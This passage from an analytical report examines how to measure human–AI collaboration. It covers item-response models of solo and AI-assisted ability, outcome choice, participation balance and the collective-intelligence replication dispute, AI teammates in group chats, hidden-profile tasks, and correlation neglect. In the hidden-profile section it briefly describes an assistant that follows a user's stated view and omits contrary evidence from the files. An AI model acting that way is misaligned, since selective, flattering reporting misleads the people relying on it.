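with AI: κ − (β + γ)

θ is the person's ability alone and κ the same person's ability with AI. β is how hard the question is for people alone, and γ is how much harder or easier it becomes with AI. Someone with θ = 0.5 has a 62 percent chance on a question with β = 0. If that person's κ is 1.2 and γ is −0.2, the log-odds with AI are 1.4 and the chance is 80 percent. Many people answered the same questions, so the model can separate an able person from a lucky one who drew easy questions.

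A model with two abilities predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one. The two abilities correlated at 0.34 overall, and at 0.64 among participants who answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability more precisely. Even at the upper end of the uncertainty around 0.64, θ does not explain 38 percent of the variation in κ. But three solo answers are too few to measure any one person's ability reliably, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals. A company that wanted to rank its analysts this way would need many more graded tasks from each.

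People alone got 55.5 percent of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71 percent and Llama alone 39 percent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised them by 16. They call these gains synergy, but this report calls them augmentation because they are measured against the person alone. However, adding the gains to people's solo average gives roughly 80 percent with GPT-4o and 72 percent with Llama, both higher than what the better partner scored alone.

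The result for GPT-4o differs from the older pattern, in which people working with a stronger AI do worse than the AI alone. Conversation may be part of the reason. In an earlier dataset that Riedl and Weidmann analyzed, people saw an AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. They did worse than people without AI on every question the AI got wrong. In the chat data, people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

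To find out who works well with AI, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for perspective-taking, meaning signs that the writer considers what the AI knows and can do. A message such as "you can't see our phone notes, so here is what the distributor said" would be rated highly. Perspective-taking predicted performance with AI better than it predicted solo performance, with which it had no clear relationship, but the interval for the difference only just excludes zero (0.02 to 1.26). The ratings correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability, which means they explain about 5 percent of its variation.

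People also got better replies on questions where their messages showed more perspective-taking than was usual for them. A stable trait, such as long experience with chatbots, can't easily explain that. But perspective-taking wasn't randomly assigned, and a clearly specified prompt could get both a high perspective-taking rating and a good reply even if its writer gave no thought to what the AI knows.

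The two-ability method is useful even if later studies don't confirm this finding. If the heat pump company has graded work from each analyst with and without the assistant, it can check whether a conversation measure predicts the grades only for work done with the assistant. A measure that predicts both sets of grades equally well probably reflects the analyst's general skill.

### One conversation judged by five outcomes

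Suppose the analyst asks the assistant for the complete Polish report, reads the draft, has two figures corrected and sends the result to six colleagues. The exchange takes four messages. The company then judges it in five ways, with these invented results:

| Outcome | How the company measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Two graders score the report without knowing how the analyst produced it | 82 out of 100, where 70 is usual |
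| Time | The analyst's hours from request to approval | 1.5 hours, where 12 is usual |
| Errors caught | Someone plants ten errors in the draft, counts those the analyst corrects, and removes the rest before grading | 2 of 10 |
| Later unaided skill | A month later, the analyst sizes the Czech market without the assistant | 45 out of 100, down from 60 before |
| Effects on colleagues | Hours that colleagues spend reading, checking and redoing the work | 9 hours more than usual |

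The conversation is a success on quality and time, but the analyst missed most of the planted errors, and the next draft may contain real ones. The analyst also seems to have lost practice in sizing a market, although one test on another country would be weak evidence. Most of the 10.5 hours saved have become work for other people. Longer documents may be one way this happens. In the Procter & Gamble proposals, people without AI averaged 381 words, and people with AI wrote about 500 more.

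This exchange will rank differently on a conversation measure depending on which outcome the company cares about. If the assistant had asked the analyst to choose between two definitions of the market and give a reason, the report would have taken longer, but the analyst might have been better prepared for the Czech report.

The evidence for the five outcomes is uneven. Researchers have mostly measured quality or accuracy, and sometimes time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues observed people for a day, and Riedl and Weidmann's participants answered about a dozen questions, so neither study can show what happens to unaided skill over months. The time spent by the analyst's colleagues is even harder to measure, because they were never in the conversation. Whether the analyst enjoyed the work is a separate outcome.

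The company should choose its main outcome based on the decision it faces, before anyone reads the transcripts. For an urgent report by an experienced analyst, quality and time may be enough. If the analyst is a trainee who will run the Polish office next year, how well they can later work without the AI is more important than saving a few hours. If one wrong figure could ruin an investment, the main outcome should be errors caught. The company should still report the other outcomes, so that readers can see what got worse as the main one improved.

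### When the AI alone is already better

As assistants improve, synergy becomes a less suitable outcome to predict. If the assistant alone scores 98 out of 100, synergy can't exceed 2 points, and graders may ordinarily disagree by more than that. The older experiments also suggest that people will often lower the score. The best predictor of synergy in the transcripts could then be how little the analyst changed the draft. An evaluator who relied on that predictor would train analysts to approve drafts without reading them, and could count this as good collaboration.

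The objection is correct for some tasks. If the assistant has all the relevant information, the answer is easy to check, and nobody needs to take responsibility for it, the company can let the assistant do the work, and there is no conversation worth measuring.

The market report doesn't meet those conditions, because no file contains the news about the distributor. An assistant working from the files alone might write an excellent report that misses the most important development of the year. Its score of 98 would then mean that the graders didn't know about the distributor either. A stronger model would still lack the news unless someone gave it the information. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do without the other.

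Average accuracy can also hide rare, expensive mistakes, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as a reason to keep people involved even when AI is more accurate on average. They suggest weighting errors by their expected cost. Suppose the assistant alone gets 97 percent of figures right and the pair gets 96 percent, because the analyst sometimes changes a correct figure. But 2 percent of the assistant's reports contain a mistake that would cost the company €1 million, compared with 0.5 percent of the pair's. The expected loss per report is €20,000 for the assistant and €5,000 for the pair. Even after adding €2,000 for the analyst's time, the pair's expected cost is €13,000 lower per report, although its synergy on accuracy is −1.

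Few companies have the data needed for this reply. Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 2 percent and 0.5 percent would take more than 800 reports in each condition. Planted errors are a practical substitute, provided they resemble the assistant's real mistakes. If analysts catch hardly any of them, the claim that human review prevents disasters is weak.

Riedl and Weidmann reply differently, arguing that stronger AI makes collaborative skill more valuable. In their data, solo ability mattered about half as much with AI as without it, while collaborative skill helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. In most of the remaining cases where people using GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the AI's advice was correct. Their claim about stronger models is a forecast, because it rests on comparing easier and harder questions for two models from 2024.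 The errors people made despite correct advice also give the objection some support, because a person who always followed correct advice would avoid them, and so would a company that left the person out.

The AI-alone score is therefore worth measuring even when synergy is the wrong target. The company can compare it with the joint score to see how much the analyst's involvement raises or lowers the grade, and needs to measure it again whenever the assistant changes. When the assistant scored 75 alone, a joint score of 80 was a success. If the next version scores 90 alone, a joint score of 80 means that the analysts are making the reports worse, unless they add something that the grade leaves out.

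## Measuring turn-taking and participation balance

Once the heat pump company has chosen an outcome, it can look for features of the conversation that predict that outcome. An obvious candidate is participation balance, which is how evenly group members share the turns, the words or the speaking time. A short program can compute it from any transcript that names the speakers. Its reputation comes largely from one well-known study, in which groups did worse when a few people did most of the talking.

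### The 2010 study of collective intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They tested 699 people in 192 groups across two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

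Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called collective intelligence, or c, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 percent in the second. It also predicted how well the groups played checkers (r = 0.52). Members' average intelligence was only weakly related to c (r = 0.15 across both studies).

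Three other features had a clearer relationship with c. Groups scored higher if their members were better at naming the emotion in photographs of eyes, a test of social sensitivity (r = 0.26). They also scored higher if they included more women (r = 0.23), mostly because the women did better on the eyes test. The variance in the number of speaking turns had the largest correlation (r = −0.41), with groups that had a few dominant speakers showing lower collective intelligence.

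A correlation of −0.41 accounts for 17 percent of the variation in c, whereas message frequency accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in team performance. But the correlation comes only from the groups that wore sensor badges. Assuming a two-sided test, the reported p-value of 0.01 implies about 40 such groups. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.6 to −0.1.

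Woolley and colleagues also put social sensitivity, speaking turns and the proportion of women into one regression. All three had similar predictive power, but only social sensitivity was statistically significant. We therefore can't tell from the data whether speaking more evenly helps a group, or whether perceptive people both let others speak and work well together. The researchers didn't ask any group to speak more evenly, so the study didn't test the effect of balance experimentally.

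Anyone who copies the measure should also watch the arithmetic. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = Σ(nᵢ − n̄)² / k

where nᵢ is the number of turns member i took, n̄ the average per member and k the number of members. If three people take 90, 20 and 10 turns, the variance is about 1,267. If they go on in the same way for twice as long, they take 180, 40 and 20 turns, and the variance is four times as large although nobody's share has changed. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean fixes this, and gives 0.89 in both cases. An evaluator who compares conversations of different lengths should use this ratio, or the members' percentage shares.

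### The dispute over the finding

Critics have questioned both the existence of c and the link between balanced talk and better results. Bates and Gupta tested the 2010 claims in three studies with 312 people and found no effect of turn-taking. According to Thingfinder (2017), a blog that quotes their abstract, they concluded that IQ determines how effective a group is. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study that followed the 2010 method, reports that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups in Bates and Gupta's data. The 2024 study also found no clear link between the variance in speaking turns and the group's score (r = 0.19, p = 0.33). The p-value implies fewer than 30 groups, so the study could have missed a small benefit from balance, but its result would be surprising if the true correlation were −0.41.

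A pair of people is the closest human comparison to a person working with an AI assistant. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, from 2025, studied pairs and reports a non-significant coefficient of 0.09 for unequal turn-taking. It also notes that Woolley and various co-authors have replicated the 2010 findings several times.

Success in replicating c seems to depend on who runs the study. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples collected up to 2019, seven of them by researchers with no connection to Woolley's group. Woolley and affiliated researchers reproduced c every time they tried, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Different tasks might explain some of this, and about 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. When Rowe and colleagues pooled the available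 samples, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40).

Credé and Howardson reanalyzed six samples and concluded that a general factor doesn't explain much of the variation across group tasks. They also suggested that differences in members' effort and ability inflated the correlations. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misinterpreted the correlations, and argued that the data don't support the suggestion that they were inflated. Both sides agreed that the measures needed improvement.

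The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for c, a general factor of collective intelligence. The best predictor of c was the group's "collaboration process", which was about twice as important as individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). Neither the abstract nor the university's summary reports a result for speaking balance, so this finding is not direct evidence for balanced speaking. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* names the processes that matter as the members' effort, their strategy for the task, and how well they use each other's knowledge and skill. A group can do all of that while one member does most of the talking. *The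 Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalyzes the same 22 studies and favors a model with three narrower factors below the general one.

Even if groups have a general collective intelligence factor (c), the evidence for balanced participation consists of a correlation from a few dozen groups and replications by the same circle of researchers, while independent tests found no effect. An evaluator of assistants therefore doesn't need to decide whether c exists.

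### Alternation and equality

A larger and more tightly controlled experiment is sometimes cited alongside the 2010 study because it also reports a benefit from "turn-taking". In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (2023), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues had people assign imaginary students to dormitory rooms. The students differed in how much they valued each room, and the assignments had to follow rules, for example that two particular students couldn't be neighbors. First, 1,200 people solved such puzzles alone, which let the researchers measure each person's skill. The researchers then formed 196 groups of three, whose members could chat by text and move students around on a shared screen.

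The researchers preregistered their main analysis. Average skill had three times as large an effect on the score as social perceptiveness, which the eyes test measures. When a model predicted the scores of groups not in its training data, skill was nearly 12 times as important as social perceptiveness.

Almaatouq and colleagues then explored how the groups had worked, an analysis they had not preregistered. Groups that sent more chat messages didn't score higher on average, but they took longer, so their score per minute was lower. Groups that got stuck may have chatted more, so this doesn't prove that chatting wasted time. Groups with a higher turn-taking index were considerably faster but scored no better.

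That index has nothing to do with who spoke. Almaatouq and colleagues counted moves in the puzzle and defined a turn as an unbroken series of moves by one player:

turn-taking index = turns / moves

Suppose three players make 10 moves each. If each makes all 10 in a row, there are 3 turns in 30 moves and the index is 0.1. If they rotate after every move, there are 30 turns and the index is 1. The players share the moves equally in both cases. Now suppose one player makes every other move, 15 in all, while the others make 10 and 5. The index is again 1, although one player has made half the moves and another only a sixth. The index measures alternation, meaning how often control passes from one player to another, but not how equally the players share the moves.

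Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that frequent alternation saves time because one player can think while another moves. That explanation has no obvious connection to the usual argument for balanced discussion, that it lets quiet members say what they know. The 2023 result therefore doesn't confirm the 2010 result.

The documentation for a tool that computes features of conversations, Conversational Featurizer's *Turn Taking Index*, adapts the formula from game moves to messages:

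index = (turns − 1) / (messages − 1)

In its example, Emily sends 5 messages in a row, Amy 10, Nikhil 2, Emily 1 and Amy 2. That makes 5 turns and 20 messages. Subtracting 1 from each total, so that a monologue scores 0, gives an index of 4/19, or 0.21. A high score on this version may not go with faster work, because the 2023 finding was about moves.

### Why the measures fail in a chat with one assistant

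An ordinary chat window gives the analyst and the assistant equal numbers of turns, so the variance in turns is always 0. With 12 messages each, there are 24 turns in 24 messages, so the alternation index is 23/23, or 1. Every conversation in the company would score as perfectly balanced on both measures, even one in which the analyst typed only "continue".

Word counts do vary, but mostly for the wrong reasons. The table shows three invented conversations about the Polish report.

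| Conversation | Turn variance | Alternation index | Analyst's words | Assistant's words | Analyst's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst explains the goal, passes on the news about the distributor and corrects two figures | 0 | 1 | 600 | 9,000 | 6% |
| The analyst sends the same messages to an assistant that writes shorter replies | 0 | 1 | 600 | 3,000 | 17% |
| The analyst pastes in a 5,000-word trade article and then approves everything | 0 | 1 | 5,100 | 9,000 | 36% |

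The analyst contributes the same in the first two conversations, but the analyst's share of the words nearly triples because of the assistant's writing style. The third conversation looks the most balanced, although the analyst makes the fewest choices in it. If the company ranked its analysts by their share of the words, it would reward them for pasting in text.

The alternation index varies where the software allows several messages in a row, but this variation can be misleading. Suppose an assistant posts five short progress notes before each of its 12 replies. The conversation then has 84 messages but still only 24 turns, so the index falls from 1 to 0.28, even though the work may be identical.

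Balance may help human groups because a dominant speaker keeps others from contributing what they know. That mechanism is also missing when an analyst works with an assistant, which has no shyness to overcome and can't keep the analyst from taking the next turn in a chat window. The analyst may still contribute too little, perhaps because a long, confident draft makes everything seem settled. An evaluator can't detect this by counting turns, because the problem lies in what the analyst decides.

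### Who sets goals, makes decisions and changes the plan

A better replacement for balance would record who controls the work. An evaluator could read the conversation together with the log of the assistant's actions, and list every decision that would have changed a figure or a conclusion in the report if it had gone the other way. For each decision, the evaluator notes who raised it and who settled it. A short list for the Polish report might look like this:

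| Decision | Raised by | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| The report must say whether to enter the market | Analyst | Analyst |
| "The market" leaves out air conditioners | Assistant | Analyst, who chose between two definitions |
| The forecast ends in 2030 | Assistant | Assistant, which says so in the draft |
| The report ignores one trade association's sales figures | Assistant | Assistant, in the log only |
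| The chapter on competitors needs rewriting after the distributor's news | Analyst | Analyst |

The analyst raised two of the five decisions and settled three. The assistant settled the other two, one of which the analyst could have noticed by reading the draft and the other only by checking the log. These counts don't depend on how wordy the assistant is. They also include changes of plan, such as the one in the last row, which show whether the analyst was still directing the work after the first brief.

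Evaluators need a strict rule for when an approval counts as a decision. If the assistant writes "I'll use 2030 unless you object" in the middle of a long message and the analyst answers "great, go on", the analyst hasn't clearly decided anything. The evaluator could count a decision as the analyst's only if the analyst proposed it, chose between options or gave a reason. Decisions also differ in importance, so it may be better to report the three or four largest separately than to count them together with minor ones.

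Some evidence suggests that researchers can code a user's contribution consistently. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026) classified how actively students were thinking in their conversations with AI companions on a learning platform. Two human raters agreed closely on which conversations were passive, with a Cohen's κ of 0.88 (κ corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). A language model agreed with them somewhat less, at 0.76 and 0.70.

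Turn counts can be misleading, as the same data show. The platform offered ready-made messages that students could send with a click. In 1,894 of the 2,723 conversations (70 percent), the student sent only these messages. Measured by turns, these students participated as much as the AI did, even though they wrote none of their messages themselves.

Who decides is harder to code than passivity, and its link with results is still a hypothesis. Aiming for an equal split of decisions would also be a mistake, because an analyst who insists on settling every detail may just be slow, and the assistant may know more about the trade statistics. The company could test a narrower prediction, such as that reports contain fewer serious errors when the analyst has settled the market definition and the forecast's main assumptions.

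### Groups with an AI member

Participation balance can vary again when several people share a conversation with an assistant. Suppose the analyst, the sales director and a colleague in Warsaw discuss Poland in a group chat where the assistant can post without being asked. Any of the three may fall silent, and the assistant may be part of the reason.

Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied groups with an AI member in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, posted in July 2026. They randomly assigned 80 undergraduates to 33 groups of three, 16 of which had an AI as one of the three members. The groups had 18 minutes of text chat to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain to a stranded climber, and halfway through they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. The researchers analyzed the chats with software that estimates, among other things,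 how much each message resembles earlier ones by the same person or by others.

SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI was the most talkative member in all 16 of its groups, and that its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in those groups were less responsive than students in all-human groups, meaning that their messages picked up less of what others had said (an average of 0.065, compared with 0.098). Others also picked up less of what they said (0.068, compared with 0.099), and they reported a weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice. The more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52), although this correlation is based on only 16 groups.

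The gap between the two kinds of group didn't grow during the session. Nixon and colleagues take this to mean that the negative effect was immediate. With 18-minute sessions and 33 groups, they could have missed a gradual change.

The comparison has a more serious problem, which the researchers acknowledge. Groups with an AI had two students and the others had three, so the number of people differed along with the presence of the AI. A third condition with two students and no AI would help separate these effects. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) lists further limits. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, with a fixed persona and a limit of 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) per message. The groups were new, had no leader and met once. The researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked, so the study can't show that its talkativeness made the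 students feel less valued. The study also has no strong measure of whether the groups decided well, so it provides evidence about how people treat each other with this kind of AI in the chat, but little about performance.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory only partly matches these results. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) compared 37 groups of three students with 37 groups of two students and a GPT-4 agent. The groups ranked 15 items by their value for surviving on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. The agent was again wordy and repetitive, but the students who worked with it were no less responsive than those in the all-human groups, and averaged slightly higher (0.092 against 0.08). The two experiments used different tasks, models and personas, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

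In the 2025 data, the balance of participation also depends heavily on whether messages or words are counted. The agent sent 23 messages on average and each student working with it about 17, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the agent's messages averaged about 31 words and the students' about 8. (The table of results swaps these two figures, which contradicts both the text and the significance tests.) Multiplying the averages gives the agent about 40 percent of its group's messages but about 72 percent of the words.

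Other designs have had the opposite effect on people. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes an earlier study in which small groups picked players for a fantasy sports team. People shared the discussion more evenly when their group had an agent that supplied facts only when asked (p = 0.039), possibly because everyone saw each answer at the same time and nobody gained an advantage from looking things up.

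*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people in discussions with a generic AI felt more heard than people in human-only discussions (5.1 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). Their posts also resembled each other less, which suggests that they discussed a wider range of ideas. But most participants had little direct contact with the AI, replying to it 0.32 times on average. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that when people and an AI steered a craft together, the AI talked more than any person did, and the whole team talked less than all-human teams. The researchers suspect that this contributed to worse performance.

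These studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't establish a general effect of AI on balance. They suggest that an agent that waits for questions affects a group differently from one that acts as a talkative peer. For the group chat about Poland, the company should calculate balance among the three people separately from the assistant's share. Suppose the people send 30, 20 and 10 messages and the assistant sends 60. The people's shares of the human messages are 50, 33 and 17 percent, and the assistant's share of all messages is 50 percent. Combining all four in one formula would mix up whether the Warsaw colleague got a say with how much the assistant posted.

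People can send messages that their team ignores. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) tested automatic measures on simulated conversations, including some in which the others never took up one speaker's ideas. The participation measure distinguished balanced conversations from unbalanced ones, but the uptake measures hardly distinguished the ignored speaker from the rest. For now, a person would have to read the chat to find out whether the group used what the Warsaw colleague said.

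### Voice conversation and stable hierarchies

An assistant's long answers are harder on the user when spoken. On a screen, the analyst can skim 9,000 words or jump to the table at the end. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, those words take an hour, while the analyst's 600 take four minutes. The analyst can't easily skip ahead, and has to interrupt to stop an answer that has gone wrong. Speaking time is therefore worth measuring in voice conversations, because it shows how much of the listener's time each answer takes. Turn counts may vary too, because either side can start talking while the other is still speaking. But a system that mistakes a pause for the end of a sentence will add turns that don't reflect how the two sides work together.

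Human pairs also show vocal synchrony, meaning that features such as pitch and loudness rise and fall together in the two speakers. Between people, this may be a sign that they are paying attention to each other. *Speaking out of turn* links video conferencing with lower vocal synchrony and lower collective intelligence in pairs. An assistant built to copy the speaker's pitch and pace would score high on synchrony even if it misunderstood the request. The human finding would transfer only if synchrony still reflected attention, or if it helped the person think or speak more clearly.

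Talk doesn't need to be evenly distributed in a team with a stable hierarchy. For example, a surgeon working with an experienced team may only need to give short instructions. Even in groups without formal ranks, equal influence isn't always best. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* studied how much each member's judgment affected the others', and found that groups did well only when influence matched skill. In its simulations, averaging everyone's first estimate worked better than discussion when members were similarly skilled, but discussion did better in the long run when skills were mixed, because members learned whom to follow.

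Rank can also keep the person who knows most from influencing the group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI agents that supported a junior member who disagreed with senior ones. With one version, the juniors typed about 130 more characters but did not send more messages. The increase was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. If the increase is real, a count of turns would have missed it. One senior participant thought juniors were more willing to speak when at least one member was on their side.

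The Polish discussion has both kinds of inequality. The sales director has the most authority, the Warsaw colleague knows the distributors, and the assistant has read the trade statistics. In a good discussion, the Warsaw colleague might do most of the talking about distributors and hardly any about factory costs. The company can't judge whether the discussion was good from each participant's share of the turns unless it also knows which facts each of them had at the start.

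## Measuring whether each side's own information is used

To judge whether a discussion used what its members knew, an evaluator needs a record of who knew what at the start. Experimenters can create this record by controlling which facts each member receives. In the hidden profile task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, experimenters give each group member only part of the evidence about several options, chosen so that each member's part favors a wrong option but all the evidence together favors the best one.

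### How a hidden profile works

The table follows an example in Stasser and Titus's article. Three people choose between options A and B. Seven facts favor A and four favor B, and all the facts are equally convincing.

| | Member X | Member Y | Member Z | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for A that everyone has | a1 | a1 | a1 | a1 |
| Facts for A that only this member has | a2, a3 | a4, a5 | a6, a7 | a2 to a7 |
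| Facts for B that everyone has | b1 to b4 | b1 to b4 | b1 to b4 | b1 to b4 |
| Balance | 3 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 4 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B |

Before the discussion, each member knows four facts for B and three for A, so an early vote would unanimously choose B, the worse option. Hearing b1 again gives nobody a reason to switch. But if X learns a4 and a6 from the others, X has five facts for A and four for B. The group needs only a few such exchanges to find the better option.

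In the 1985 experiment, groups of four students chose a student body president. The best candidate had eight positive traits and the two rivals had four each. In one version, each member read about only two of the best candidate's positive traits but all four of one rival's. The best candidate won in 83 percent of the groups when every member had the full descriptions, and in 18 percent when members had only parts of them.

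Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why groups talk mostly about what everyone already knows. One is simple probability. If each member who has a fact mentions it with probability p, the chance that it comes up in a group where n members have it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.4, a fact that only one member has comes up 40 percent of the time, and a fact that all three have comes up 78 percent. The other reason is that people more readily recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer. In the example, everyone starts out preferring B and has all the facts for B.

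What to measure depends on whether groups fail because they spend too large a share of their time on common facts or because they bring up too few unique ones. Winquist and Larson found that decision quality depended only on how much unique information the groups discussed. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise attribute failure to pooling too little information rather than to a bias toward shared facts. An evaluator should therefore count the unique facts that come up, not just calculate their share of the conversation.

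Bringing up a fact may not be enough for the group to use it. *Listing and structuring of discussion content* (Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2009) reports that people stick to a mistaken first preference even when no group process pushes them to. In the paper's own experiment, listing and organizing the content of a discussion helped individuals identify the best option.

### The evidence from 72 studies

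Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, pooled 72 studies with 4,795 groups. They distinguished two measures of information sharing. Uniqueness is how much a group discusses facts that only one member had. Openness is how much information members share in general, regardless of who already knew it. Researchers often measure openness with a questionnaire, for example by asking whether members kept each other up to date.

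The corrected correlation with team performance was ρ = 0.50 for uniqueness and 0.32 for openness. The uncorrected correlations were 0.44 and 0.28, so uniqueness accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in performance and openness for about 8 percent. The table gives the corrected correlations by outcome, with the number of studies in parentheses.

| Outcome | Uniqueness (ρ) | Openness (ρ) | Both together (ρ) |
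|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.50 (25) | 0.32 (19) | 0.42 (43) |
| Decision effectiveness, such as choosing the correct option | 0.47 (21) | 0.35 (11) | 0.45 (31) |
| Subjective performance, such as ratings | 0.49 (2) | 0.48 (2) | 0.51 (4) |
| Objective performance, such as profit or a simulator score | 0.24 (2) | 0.22 (6) | 0.21 (8) |

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch caution that differences in method may explain part of the gap between uniqueness and openness. Studies of uniqueness more often used experimental manipulations, newly formed groups and decisions with a best answer. Studies of openness relied more on questionnaires after the event, existing teams and a wider mix of outcomes. The table supports this caution, since the overall gap of 0.18 shrinks to 0.12 among decision tasks and nearly disappears for the other two outcomes, although those comparisons include very few studies.

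The benchmark also depends heavily on which outcome is measured. If the heat pump company checks whether a recommendation fits the evidence, the relevant benchmark is 0.45. If it waits to see its profits in Poland, 0.21 is closer, since many other things affect profit.

Marlow and colleagues later estimated only 0.23 for measures that count how often particular facts come up. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because their category also included facts that everyone already had, while the 2009 average includes experiments that controlled who received which facts.

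Across 23 studies, groups were strongly biased toward discussing shared information (ρ = 0.69, where a value near 0 would mean equal discussion time for shared and unique facts). The bias was 0.62 for tasks with a demonstrably correct answer and 0.86 for matters of judgment, though only four studies covered matters of judgment. Whether to enter the Polish market is partly a matter of judgment. Groups also shared more information when they needed it least, because more of their members could have decided correctly alone (ρ = 0.52).

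### What carries over to an analyst and an assistant

The case for transfer is stronger for this measure than for message counts or participation balance. A good recommendation needs both the analyst's news about the distributor and the assistant's reading of the trade statistics. Pairs can differ a great deal in how many facts they share with each other. The outcome, a decision that fits all the evidence, is also the same as in most of the human studies.

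The reasons facts stay hidden are only partly the same. With two parties, shared facts have a smaller advantage in getting mentioned. If each party has a 40 percent chance of mentioning a fact it has, a shared fact comes up 64 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent in a group of three. The two parties' chances of mentioning a fact will also rarely be equal, since the assistant writes so much more. Neither party has a list of what the other doesn't know.

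An assistant also has no preference to defend in the human sense, but it may follow the user's stated view. If the analyst begins with "I think we should launch at €9,000", the assistant may look for evidence that supports that price and fail to mention a competitor's price cut recorded in the files. The result resembles a human hidden profile. To avoid it, the analyst could ask for the evidence before stating a view. Persuading the assistant to be more open-minded would be the wrong remedy.

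### When the assistant repeats what the analyst knows

An analyst can also mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion, as in the earlier example of the newsletter's growth figure. Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect, and it can reverse a decision. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds on entering Poland. A trade article doubles the odds in favor, and a call from Warsaw cuts them to a third. The odds are now 2 to 3, so the company should stay out. Then the assistant recommends entry based on the same article. An analyst who treats this as new evidence doubles the odds again, to 4 to 3, and recommends entry.

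The MIT study that WebWire reported in November 2026 models it mathematically. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, define overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Trust, β, is the weight that the person gives the AI's evidence relative to the weight it deserves. If the person ignores overlap completely, a sufficiently weak AI makes decisions worse whenever

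λ > 1 − β/2

With full trust (β = 1), this can happen once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence, but the loss in accuracy may be small. For a person who is right 76 percent of the time alone, the model's accuracy formula gives a maximum loss of about 1 percentage point at full trust and 90 percent overlap, whatever the AI's ability.

Kong and colleagues reanalyzed an existing dataset, ChatBench, and ran no new experiment, although WebWire's summary could give the impression that they had observed people making this mistake. In ChatBench, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions. The dataset covers the same subjects and the same two AI models as Riedl and Weidmann's study. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 cases from 315 people who had first answered alone and stated their confidence, then answered again with the AI. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent.

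These data provide little support for double-counting as the main problem. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. By subject, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. People gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285). At that weight, under the formula, harm is possible only when overlap exceeds 0.86. The data also rule out the possibility that people ignored overlap completely, but they don't show how well people allowed for it.

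Trusting the AI too little reduced accuracy more than trusting it too much, at least with the stronger model. People followed GPT-4o 70 percent of the time when it disagreed with their first answers. A simulated rule that followed it 92 percent of the time raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent, close to the 88.4 percent that GPT-4o scored alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's figures, people with GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o alone, but Kong and colleagues kept only cases where the AI recommended a definite answer. With Llama, the simulated rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real people, probably because they could judge the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

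Exam questions aren't market reports, though. An analyst who reads the same newsletters as the assistant may have a much higher overlap, and the AI member in the UC Irvine experiment also contributed less new information than the students did. In an earlier paper, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose a measure that takes this into account. The marginal value of the AI's information A to someone who already has information H is

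v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

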